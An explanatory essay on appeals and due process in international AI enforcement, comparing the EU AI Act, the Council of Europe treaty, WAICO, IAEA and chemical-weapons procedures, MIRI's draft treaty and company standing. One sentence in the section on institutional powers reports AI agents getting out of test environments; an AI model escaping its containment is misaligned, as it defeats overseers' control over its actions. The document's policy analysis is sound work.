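# Appeals and due process in international AI compliance and enforcement

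## Who can accuse, and who can be accused

Due process in international AI enforcement is the set of rules on how a state or company can respond when an institution above the national level accuses it of breaking agreed rules on AI. It covers what evidence the accuser may use, how the accused may reply, and whether another body can review the decision. Lawyers have argued over these questions for decades in arms control, trade, aviation and sport, where standing institutions already judge states, firms and individuals. AI has very few such institutions yet. The European Commission is currently the only body above the national level that can punish a company for breaking rules written for AI models, and its authority covers only the European Union's market.

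A *compliance body* is an international or supranational institution that decides whether a state or company has kept agreed AI rules. A supranational institution, such as the European Commission, holds powers that its member states have transferred to it, so it doesn't need their consent in each case. A *finding* is the compliance body's formal conclusion that a state or company broke a rule. The *accused party* is the state or company against which the body proposes or makes a finding.

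Under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk, and a firm that builds its product on someone else's model can lodge a complaint against the maker. Only the complaint alleges wrongdoing, and neither is a finding. The Commission may look into either and conclude that nobody did anything wrong, and any fine would come only after a finding.

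*Due process* is the minimum fairness that a compliance body owes an accused party: notice of the accusation, a chance to answer it, an impartial decision-maker, reasons for the decision, and review. These protections depend on one another. An accused party cannot prepare an answer without notice, and it has little to challenge on review if it never received reasons for the decision.

A wrong finding can do permanent damage, even if it is later corrected. A company that loses access to a market for six months may permanently lose its customers to a rival. If inspectors seize chips under a treaty, the host state loses computing capacity that its banks or hospitals may depend on, and the inspectors may learn trade secrets. Other states may impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, use force. In 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that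 search teams later failed to find. The two governments acted on their own allegation, without a finding from any compliance body, while UN inspectors were still at work and had reported no stockpiles of such weapons.

Clearing a state that did break the rules also does harm, because the other members will doubt that the treaty protects them. Each added step of procedure also gives a real violator more time. How much due process an AI regime can offer depends partly on how quickly a state can do what the treaty forbids, which in AI can be a matter of days.

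### What each institution can decide

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate the model, restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The accused is a company, which can be based anywhere as long as it offers the model in the EU. By early December 2026 the Commission had reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that got out of test environments, but it had made no finding against either.

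The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its obligations fall on states. Each party must report periodically to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have joined, and parties must settle disputes about the treaty through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty gives nobody the power to impose fines, and a company cannot be accused under it. A breach would also be hard to establish. The treaty sets no numerical limit that a training run could exceed, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) allows each state "a certain margin of flexibility". A government may pass new measures or keep existing ones, rely on non-binding guidance, and decide how to balance the interests in each sector.

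The negotiators chose this looseness. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the talks, describes a trade-off between depth and breadth. The Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible text that many states might join to an ambitious one that few would. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also pushed for flexibility, above all on duties for private companies. Campaign groups such as Access Now warned that a treaty without enforceable rights could become little more than a declaration of principles. The final text exempts most private-sector activity and national security uses.

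The bargain has not yet brought wide participation. By August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the treaty and none had ratified it. The treaty enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if five states had ratified it that autumn, it could not have taken effect before January 2027.

China has focused on a different kind of organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a note from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.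 Most of the members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The published agreement creates a Council of member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Their work is to train people, match countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it, and bring national strategies and technical standards closer together.

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article and mentions no power to inspect, judge or punish a member, and no clause on disputes. This is weak evidence that the agreement lacks a disputes clause, because a commentary can omit a clause, and founding treaties often include one that sends disagreements about the text to consultation. A clause of that kind would not give the Council the power to judge a member.

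If the members ever gave WAICO that job, they would need to change its design. The Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so an accused state would face a political vote of its peers. If WAICO had only the minimum of three members, two would make a quorum. WAICO may also take money from corporations if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes, which could create a conflict of interest if it later had to judge them. A member can also leave on a year's notice.

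WAICO may not yet exist in law, because its agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of 38 founding members to do so, which means the agreement still needed two more ratifications at that point.

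The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras does not think either can lead to binding law, and sees no UN discussion of a treaty to regulate AI.

The nearest thing to a proposal from governments for a global compliance body is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). (Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.) The President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September with the names of leaders and ministers from some twenty countries and of the President of the European Commission. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and on governments to share reporting of serious incidents. Its last point calls on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability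 thresholds. Stanciuc's news report, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), changed "enable verification" to "verify compliance", which goes further than the signatories did. An institution that enables verification might only collect measurements and pass them on, leaving each government to draw its own conclusion. An accused state would then have no finding to appeal against.

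Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, though the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement, so the two projects are not quite rivals.

American opposition is the largest obstacle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. American resistance predates the current administration. Hoxtell recounts that under the previous one, American negotiators at the Council of Europe were willing to accept a binding treaty but pushed to limit it to governments' own use of AI.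 Most of the leading developers are American companies, so a compliance body that the United States stayed out of could still accuse them but would have trouble getting access to their data centres or records.

No global body can yet make a binding finding that a state or a company broke an AI rule. Two older institutions come closest. The UN Security Council can order measures against whatever it regards as a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. The International Court of Justice can issue binding judgments between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, but it can't hear cases against companies, and it would need a rule to apply. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create both the rule and the institution, including one on superintelligence with an article on disputes, but no government has adopted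 any of them.

### A disputed training run

Suppose that such a treaty is in force. It forbids any training run above 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and sets up a compliance body that monitors large data centres and can make findings. Company B runs a data centre in State A with 20,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips have the combined capacity of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. Company B has declared that it uses these chips only to answer users' requests with existing models, not for training. The monitors then report a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. State A and Company B both deny it.

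A rough calculation shows how easily the run could have taken place. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that in practice. The whole data centre then delivers

20,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second.

At that rate, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations takes a little over four days and passes the legal limit after about 35 hours. A procedure that takes weeks would therefore end after the model had been trained, unless the body can order a pause first.

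At the same rate, the data centre could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year, so the alleged run would use little more than 1% of its annual capacity. Company B could have hidden a run of that size among ordinary work. But a high total count of operations is not proof against the company, since a busy data centre performs 10^24 operations every day and a half while doing only what Company B declared. The monitors therefore have to show that the chips were training a model and that the work formed a single run.

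None of the institutions that exist in 2026 could settle the matter. The Commission could act only if Company B offered the resulting model in the EU, and even then the AI Act does not ban training above a given size. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and places extra duties on its provider, only above 10^25 operations, more than three times the alleged figure. If the Council of Europe's treaty were in force, it would give other states a way to negotiate with State A. According to Magliveras, WAICO's agreement sets no limit on training. State A might also say that the data centre is military, and the AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty and WAICO's mandate all exclude military AI.

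Several events could explain what the monitors reported. They may have mistaken an unusual pattern of serving for training. Company B may have carried out several smaller runs, each within the limit, in which case its declaration was false but it did not break the rule at issue. A customer who rents the chips may have trained a model without telling Company B. The report may also be right, and the company may be lying. State A's denial is hard to weigh because the government may have checked the data centre, may be covering for the company, or may just be repeating what the company told it.

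## What a finding of non-compliance is and when it is final

The dispute over State A's data centre could involve four separate acts that people often confuse. An *alarm* is a monitor's report that something looks wrong. An *allegation* is another state's claim that the accused party broke a rule. A *finding* of non-compliance can come only from the compliance body. A *penalty* is a punishment that somebody imposes in response, such as sanctions or the seizure of chips. An accused party may have a right to contest some of these acts but not others.

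A finding is *final* when no other body can change it. A final finding doesn't have to be permanent, because the body that made it can usually decide later that the state has returned to compliance.

A finding of non-compliance can harm the accused party even if no penalty follows. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers would comply with an AI treaty mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. If that is right, most of the damage occurs when the compliance body announces its finding, and a right to appeal only the penalty would do little to protect the accused party.

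### Nuclear safeguards and the finding on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors and technical staff investigate under a Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states that makes the findings.

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state fails to remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the IAEA's assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the IAEA may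 suspend the state's membership rights. The Security Council decides whether to impose trade sanctions and other heavy penalties.

Each state also has its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's, published as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the IAEA's standard model. Article 19 lets the Board report Iran to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board must give Iran "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Article 21 entitles Iran to ask the Board to consider questions about the agreement and to take part in the discussion. Under Article 22, either side can send most unresolved disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. But Article 22 excludes disputes over findings under Article 19 and anything the Board does because of them.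 The Board can also demand urgent action from Iran during an arbitration.

Iran can therefore argue its case before the Board makes an Article 19 finding but cannot take the finding to arbitrators afterwards. The lack of arbitration matters more because the Board only has to conclude that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion, not that Iran diverted anything. The Board could make the same finding against a state that diverted nothing but lost its records in a fire.

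The case against Iran shows how the four acts follow one another. The alarm was the Director General's report of 31 May 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, named for the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and that the IAEA could not tell what had become of the material. Iran replied in a written note, which the IAEA circulated. The allegation came from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which drafted a resolution. The Board made the finding when it adopted the resolution on 12 June by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). All four accusers sit on the Board and voted on the finding, while Iran had no seat that year.

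The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contains two separate findings against Iran. In paragraph 3 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. In paragraph 4 it found that the IAEA could not verify that no diversion had taken place, which is the Article 19 test. The Board then put off its report to the Security Council and expressed support for talks between Iran and the United States.

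Article 22 excludes Article 19 findings from arbitration but does not mention findings under the Statute, so Iran could argue that paragraph 3 raises an ordinary dispute about how the agreement applies, which arbitrators could hear. Winning that argument would change little, because the paragraph 4 finding would stand and would be enough for a report to the Security Council.

Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, spoke to the Board on the day of the vote. In his *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi* (2025) he objected that the Director General had reopened older issues, all of which the Board had closed in December 2015. He said that the IAEA had relied on intelligence from a third party, including fabricated documents, and that Iran had found signs of sabotage that could explain uranium particles at two of the sites. He also disputed modified Code 3.1, which requires early design information about new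 nuclear facilities. Iran considers it a voluntary measure and dropped it after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. The Board considers it an obligation that Iran accepted in 2003 and cannot suspend on its own. Najafi also pointed out that Iran has 3% of the world's nuclear facilities but receives more than 20% of the IAEA's verification work.

The inspection figures are a weak defence, since close inspection of declared sites proves little about undeclared ones. The objection about 2015 is partly right. It does not apply to the paragraph 3 finding, which concerns Iran's conduct since 2019. But the Board also relied on a discrepancy in uranium from experiments in 1995–2000, a matter Iran maintains the IAEA settled in 2015. An outside tribunal could have decided whether the earlier decision still held. Instead the Board judged the effect of its own resolution, so Iran was held to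 the Board's decisions more strictly than the Board was.

The claims about sabotage and forgery are factual, so somebody would have to test them against the evidence, but the Board voted the same day that Najafi made them. The dispute over Code 3.1 is about interpretation, and as Article 22 is worded, either side could still take it to arbitration.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the finding, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). An operation of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the finding caused the attack. But no appeal could have been decided before the attack began.

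The Board took another fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council, voting to do so on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Security Council is unlikely to act, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the decision and both hold a veto. After a similar report in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not.

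Accounts differ on why Iran was referred to the UN Security Council in 2026. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the referral was for Iran's failure to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites, the subject of the June 2025 finding. The Arms Control Association attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed facilities, and dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026.

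The difference matters for Iran's defence. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on the Israeli and American attacks. The attacks might excuse Iran for keeping inspectors out of damaged sites, but not for failures the Board had listed the day before the first strike. Whether an armed attack suspends a state's duty to admit inspectors is a legal question, but arbitrators cannot hear it if the Board deals with the refusal under Article 19.

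### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives an accused state more chances to end a case early. Its compliance body has an Executive Council of 41 elected states and a Conference of all member states.

Under Article IX, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, and the other must reply within ten days. The doubting state can also send its request through the Executive Council and ask again if the answer is inadequate. An adequate answer can settle the matter before anyone proposes a finding.

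A member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site on another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. A few allies therefore cannot block an inspection of an accused state. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

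After the inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accused state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Both states may take part in the review, and an accuser that abused that right may have to pay for the inspection. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these protections would work in a bitter dispute.

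Article XII leaves the main penalties to the Conference. It can suspend a state's rights on the Council's recommendation, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities behind earlier attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights. Syria could argue its case before the full membership, but the vote was a second political decision, about the penalty, and not an appeal against the finding.

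Article XIV deals with disputes about what the Convention means. Two states can take such a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree. The Council and the Conference can also ask the court for an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's permission. An accused state cannot use either route on its own to overturn a finding.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, adapted parts of this procedure for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft text. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit as in the State A example.

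Under the draft's Article XI, a state notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. Scher and colleagues halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days because AI development moves quickly, and they suspect five may still be too long. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask an Executive Council to adjudicate. The Council can have technical staff gather documents and hold closed sessions with experts. If it determines that the state broke the agreement, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

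Article III makes the United States and China the only initial members of this Council, though the Council can expand. A proposal for a "proactive" decision fails without consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that the rule does not cover a finding, because a finding responds to a complaint. While the Council has two members, this argument makes no difference, because a majority also requires both votes. Either country can therefore block a finding against itself or an ally. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the requesting and the inspected state from voting on whether an inspection request is abusive, but the draft has no such rule for the Council's decisions.

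Other states have much less protection. They must answer within five days but have no right to attend the Council's deliberations, because the Council chooses which outside states to invite. Articles III, XI and XII provide no appeal to a court, to arbitrators or to the wider membership. Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but their own article on disputes omits that route.

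An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, spread power more widely. It proposed a council of 15 states that would make most decisions by majority, so no single state could have blocked a finding. A conference of all the parties would have considered compliance cases that the council reported to it. States would also have had a narrow right, unrelated to findings, to appeal against excessive delays in approving a training run. The November draft drops the conference and the appeal. Scher and colleagues say the smaller council reflects where power over AI lies and keeps the agreement flexible.

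The draft allows a penalty without a finding of non-compliance. Under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", and the Council reviews them afterwards. If the United States or China carried out a strike, it could block a conclusion that the strike was unjustified.

The accused state's rights at each stage compare as follows:

| Act | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
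|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Can answer the Director General's report before the Board | Can take part in the Council's review of an inspection report | No right in Articles III, XI or XII |
| Allegation | Can reply in the Board's discussion | Can reply within ten days; the Council can stop an abusive inspection request | Must reply within five days |
| Finding | No arbitration of Article 19 findings | No appeal; the International Court of Justice only if both states agree | No appeal; the United States and China can block it |
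| Penalty | No arbitration if it follows from an Article 19 finding | Can argue before the Conference | Can complain to the Council about misuse of Protective Actions |

### The case for final findings

Someone could argue that the Council's findings under an AI treaty should be final, with no appeal, because violations happen faster than any appeal, the best evidence is secret, the response to a violation is a political judgement, and states will join only if outside judges cannot overrule them.

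Speed is the easiest premise to test. The alleged run in State A takes a little over four days, and State A has five days to explain itself. Both the finding and any appeal would come too late to stop the run, so the body would need a power to pause the chips first. Once the chips are idle, the other states lose little by waiting for an appeal, although State A and Company B keep losing money. Speed is a better argument against an appeal when the penalty cannot be undone, as with an airstrike, but that permanence is equally a reason to check the facts first. In Iran's case, the fifteen months between the finding and the referral left time for at least a short review.

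States that supply intelligence may refuse to show it to a tribunal, for fear of exposing their sources. This problem affects only part of the File, meaning all the documents and data that the compliance body holds on a case. The Board decided in its June 2025 resolution to publish the Director General's reports on Iran, so an outside reviewer could have examined much of the reasoning without seeing any intelligence. Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely, because an accused state cannot expose a forged document that it has never seen. The need to protect sources justifies limiting who sees the evidence, but not ruling out review altogether.

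The argument from political judgement holds for only part of the decision. Whether to report Iran to the Security Council while it was negotiating with the United States was a political choice, and judges would have been badly placed to make it. But whether Code 3.1 bound Iran was a legal question, and whether sabotage explained the uranium particles was a factual one. A treaty could let an independent panel review the facts and the law and leave the response to the political council. Courts have already reviewed sanctions that began with a political council. Governments probably can't separate the facts from the response, because they vote on the facts with the consequences in mind, and this is a good reason to have somebody else check the facts.

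The premise about states' consent is the hardest to answer, because a treaty that the United States or China refuses to join would achieve little. Finke expects states to see an expert council's judgement about AI risk as a limit on their sovereignty, and so to be less willing to sign. Finke was discussing when to relax limits on AI, but the same worry would apply to a tribunal with power over findings of non-compliance.

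But an appeal that can only cancel a finding takes control from the states that made the finding, and takes no sovereignty from the accused state. Consent therefore explains why the two great powers would want a veto for themselves and might resist an appeal for everyone else, but other states have the opposite interest. The draft needs nearly all of them to join, because a developer could otherwise move its chips to a country outside the treaty.

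States have accepted binding arbitration over nuclear safeguards before. Iran accepted it in 1974 for all disputes except those over Article 19 findings and what follows from them. Fisher (2023) describes similar clauses in an older kind of safeguards agreement that covers specific items rather than all of a state's nuclear material. Under these clauses, any party can request arbitration of a dispute about the agreement's interpretation or application.

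Leaving the treaty would not help a state that rejected a finding. Under the draft's Article XV, the state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving. An appeal therefore matters more than it would if states could realistically leave.

### What State A could contest

Suppose State A is neither the United States nor China and the treaty follows Scher and colleagues' draft. The monitors' report is an alarm. The matter becomes an allegation when a neighbouring government notifies State A of its concern. State A acknowledges the notice within 36 hours, and by the fifth day it provides Company B's explanation that the chips were serving an unusual burst of requests.

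The Council can now decide the case without State A present. If the United States and China both believe the monitors, they can make State A give up all 20,000 chips. At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that hardware would cost roughly $625 million. State A could not easily argue that the model was harmless, because Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limit is aimed at superintelligence. It would have nobody to appeal to. But if State A were a close ally of either power, a single veto could end the case even if the training run had taken place.

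Rules like those for nuclear safeguards would let State A speak to the board before the vote. But to find non-compliance, the board would need to conclude only that the monitors could not verify that no illegal run had occurred. If an illegal run could be small enough to hide among ordinary work, the monitors might be unable to verify this for an honest operator with incomplete logs.

Under a procedure like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, State A would have ten days to reply, could take part in the review of any challenge inspection, and could argue against suspension before the full membership. But it could not require anyone to reconsider whether Company B had trained the model.

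## Whether a company can defend itself or must rely on its state

State A can reply to an accusation under each of these procedures. Company B owns the 20,000 chips and may know better than anyone what they were used for, but it has no right to speak. If the Council under MIRI's draft made State A give up the chips, Company B would lose them because of a finding it could not contest.

*Standing* is the right to bring or answer a case. *Attribution* is the decision about whose act a violation was. Company B is worst off when the compliance body attributes the training run to the company but gives standing only to the state. The company must then rely for its defence on a government that may not know the facts, or that would benefit if the company took the blame.

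States sign treaties, but companies do most of the AI development, so a treaty limit on training binds a company only once its government has turned the limit into national law. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a company's conduct counts as the state's own only in special cases, such as when the state directed or controlled that conduct. Even when it doesn't, the state may have broken a separate duty to supervise the company.

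A company harmed by a foreign state's unlawful act has traditionally had to ask its own government to take up the claim, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. The International Court of Justice confirmed in the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970) that a state alone decides whether to protect a company, how far, and when to stop. A government could, for example, drop a company's claim in exchange for a trade deal.

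### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest AI proposal in which the state answers for its companies. It would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than firms. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt agreed safety rules and show that it can enforce them. In one version, the country would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

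Other states would penalize an uncertified country by refusing to import products that contain its AI, and could also refuse to export AI chips to it. A country might have to adopt these trade bans to keep its own certificate, which would make punishing violators the default.

Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' safety oversight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if it judges that country's oversight inadequate. An airline with an excellent safety record can therefore lose its American routes if its government employs too few competent inspectors.

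If State A had ten AI developers and lost its certificate over Company B, the other nine would lose their export markets too. Nobody would have accused them of anything, so they would have no charge to contest. This collective penalty is useful because it gives the nine a strong reason to press their government to supervise Company B. But it is also so large that the organisation might hesitate to impose it for a single breach.

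Trager and colleagues have a good reason for keeping the organisation from dealing directly with companies. States with leading developers fear that international inspectors would pass secrets to rivals, and using a national regulator reduces that risk. Smaller states could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them, but the home state would still impose any legal penalty. A company could challenge that penalty in its national courts, but those courts would probably have no power over the international inspectors whose report led to the penalty.

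### What American courts would give a developer

Under certification, a company's protection depends on its own country's law. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine what this would mean if the government licensed AI models. (Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty.)

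American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a case needs. They weigh the importance of the private interest, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

A developer seeking a hearing must first show that it had a legitimate claim to what it was denied. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract, and the Supreme Court held that he was owed no hearing because he had only hoped for renewal. A developer refused its first licence is in a similar position, although Mark and Scher warn that money spent on preparing a model might create an expectation that a court would protect. They suggest that licences should expire unless renewed, so that the government does not create an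 indefinite entitlement. Such a rule would leave developers with weaker protection at every renewal.

A developer that already holds a licence has a stronger claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents unless they put up money to cover possible damages. The Supreme Court ruled that the state must first hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. Mark and Scher infer that a court might require a similar hearing before the government revokes an AI licence. They expect an exception for emergencies, since courts have let officials seize diseased food before hearing from its owner.

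The refused applicant may do better under the First Amendment, which protects speech. If courts decided that it covers releasing a model, the licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. This protection is uncertain, since Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

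The United States has no general licensing scheme for models, and the think tank R Street notes that an executive order of June 2026 ruled one out. But on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the government had published no criteria for the decision and that customers in allied countries usually had no contractual remedy. International access to Fable returned on 1 July.

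War on the Rocks reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit against the order on 23 June, arguing that the government had no legal authority to issue it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also casts doubt on the legal basis, because a user who sends a question to a model never receives the model itself. An order against one company can harm many others, so a compliance body would have to decide which of them may bring a case.

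Anthropic did go to court over a different order. In March 2026 the Secretary of War designated it a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. He relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, describes the results. Anthropic's claims included a denial of due process, and on 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on all but one of them. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, saying that national security judgements called for more deference.

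Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the Secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

A rich American company with good lawyers got opposite rulings from two American courts within a month. A government that punished a developer because of an international finding would probably cite national security too, and some judges would defer to it. Company B would be even worse off if the American government banned its products, because American courts have held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States cannot claim constitutional due process.

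### Mining companies at the Seabed Disputes Chamber

The law of the sea lets some companies argue their own cases. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company needs a contract from the Authority and a member state to sponsor it. It can then appear in its own name before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg.

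Article 187 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a contractor bring a case before the Chamber about what its contract means, acts of the Authority that directly affect its legitimate interests, or damage the Authority wrongfully caused. A sponsored applicant that has met the conditions can challenge the refusal of a contract. An AI developer with the same right could contest a refused licence without first proving that it was entitled to one, as *Roth* requires.

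The sponsoring state receives notice of the case and may make written or oral statements, but the company runs its own case. The Authority can fine a contractor, or suspend or end its contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but it must normally wait until the contractor has had a chance to go to court. The Chamber cannot strike down the Authority's rules or substitute its own judgement on matters the Convention leaves to the Authority.

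In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Chamber also said that a sponsoring state is not automatically liable when its contractor breaks the rules. The state must use due diligence, which includes passing suitable laws and enforcing them. If it has done so, only the contractor is liable, and the Chamber recognised that some damage might then go uncompensated.

This is a promising model for AI, but by the end of 2024 no contractor had brought a case to judgment. The company's standing also depends on its sponsor. If the state withdraws its sponsorship, the company must find another sponsor or lose its contract, so a government can pressure a company that embarrasses it in court.

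### The World Bank's two tiers

The World Bank punishes companies without involving their home states. It lends to governments, which use the money to hire contractors for roads, hospitals and other projects. Firms that compete for this work accept the Bank's rules against fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstruction. The main penalty is *debarment*, a ban on Bank-financed contracts.

The Bank's investigators send their accusation and evidence to the Suspension and Debarment Officer, a Bank official who works separately from them. If the Officer finds the evidence sufficient, the Officer sends the firm a notice with the accusation, the evidence and a recommended sanction. In most cases the Officer also suspends the firm from new contracts. The firm has 30 days to send an explanation, which may persuade the Officer to withdraw the case or reduce the sanction.

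The firm also has 90 days from the notice to take the case to the second tier, the Sanctions Board, whose members come from outside the Bank. If it does nothing, the recommended sanction takes effect, and most cases end this way. If it contests the case, the Board considers the evidence afresh, can hold a hearing, and may impose a lighter sanction, a heavier one or none. The Board's decision is final. The system sanctions a few dozen firms and individuals in a typical year. The usual starting point is a three-year debarment that ends only if the firm meets conditions such as improving its compliance programme. Four regional development banks generally enforce the Bank's debarments of more than a year, so a firm can also lose work funded by those banks.

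When a firm blames a rogue employee, the Board decides whether the firm is responsible by considering whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job and for the firm's benefit, and whether the firm had adequate controls. A compliance body could ask similar questions about a data centre and its customers.

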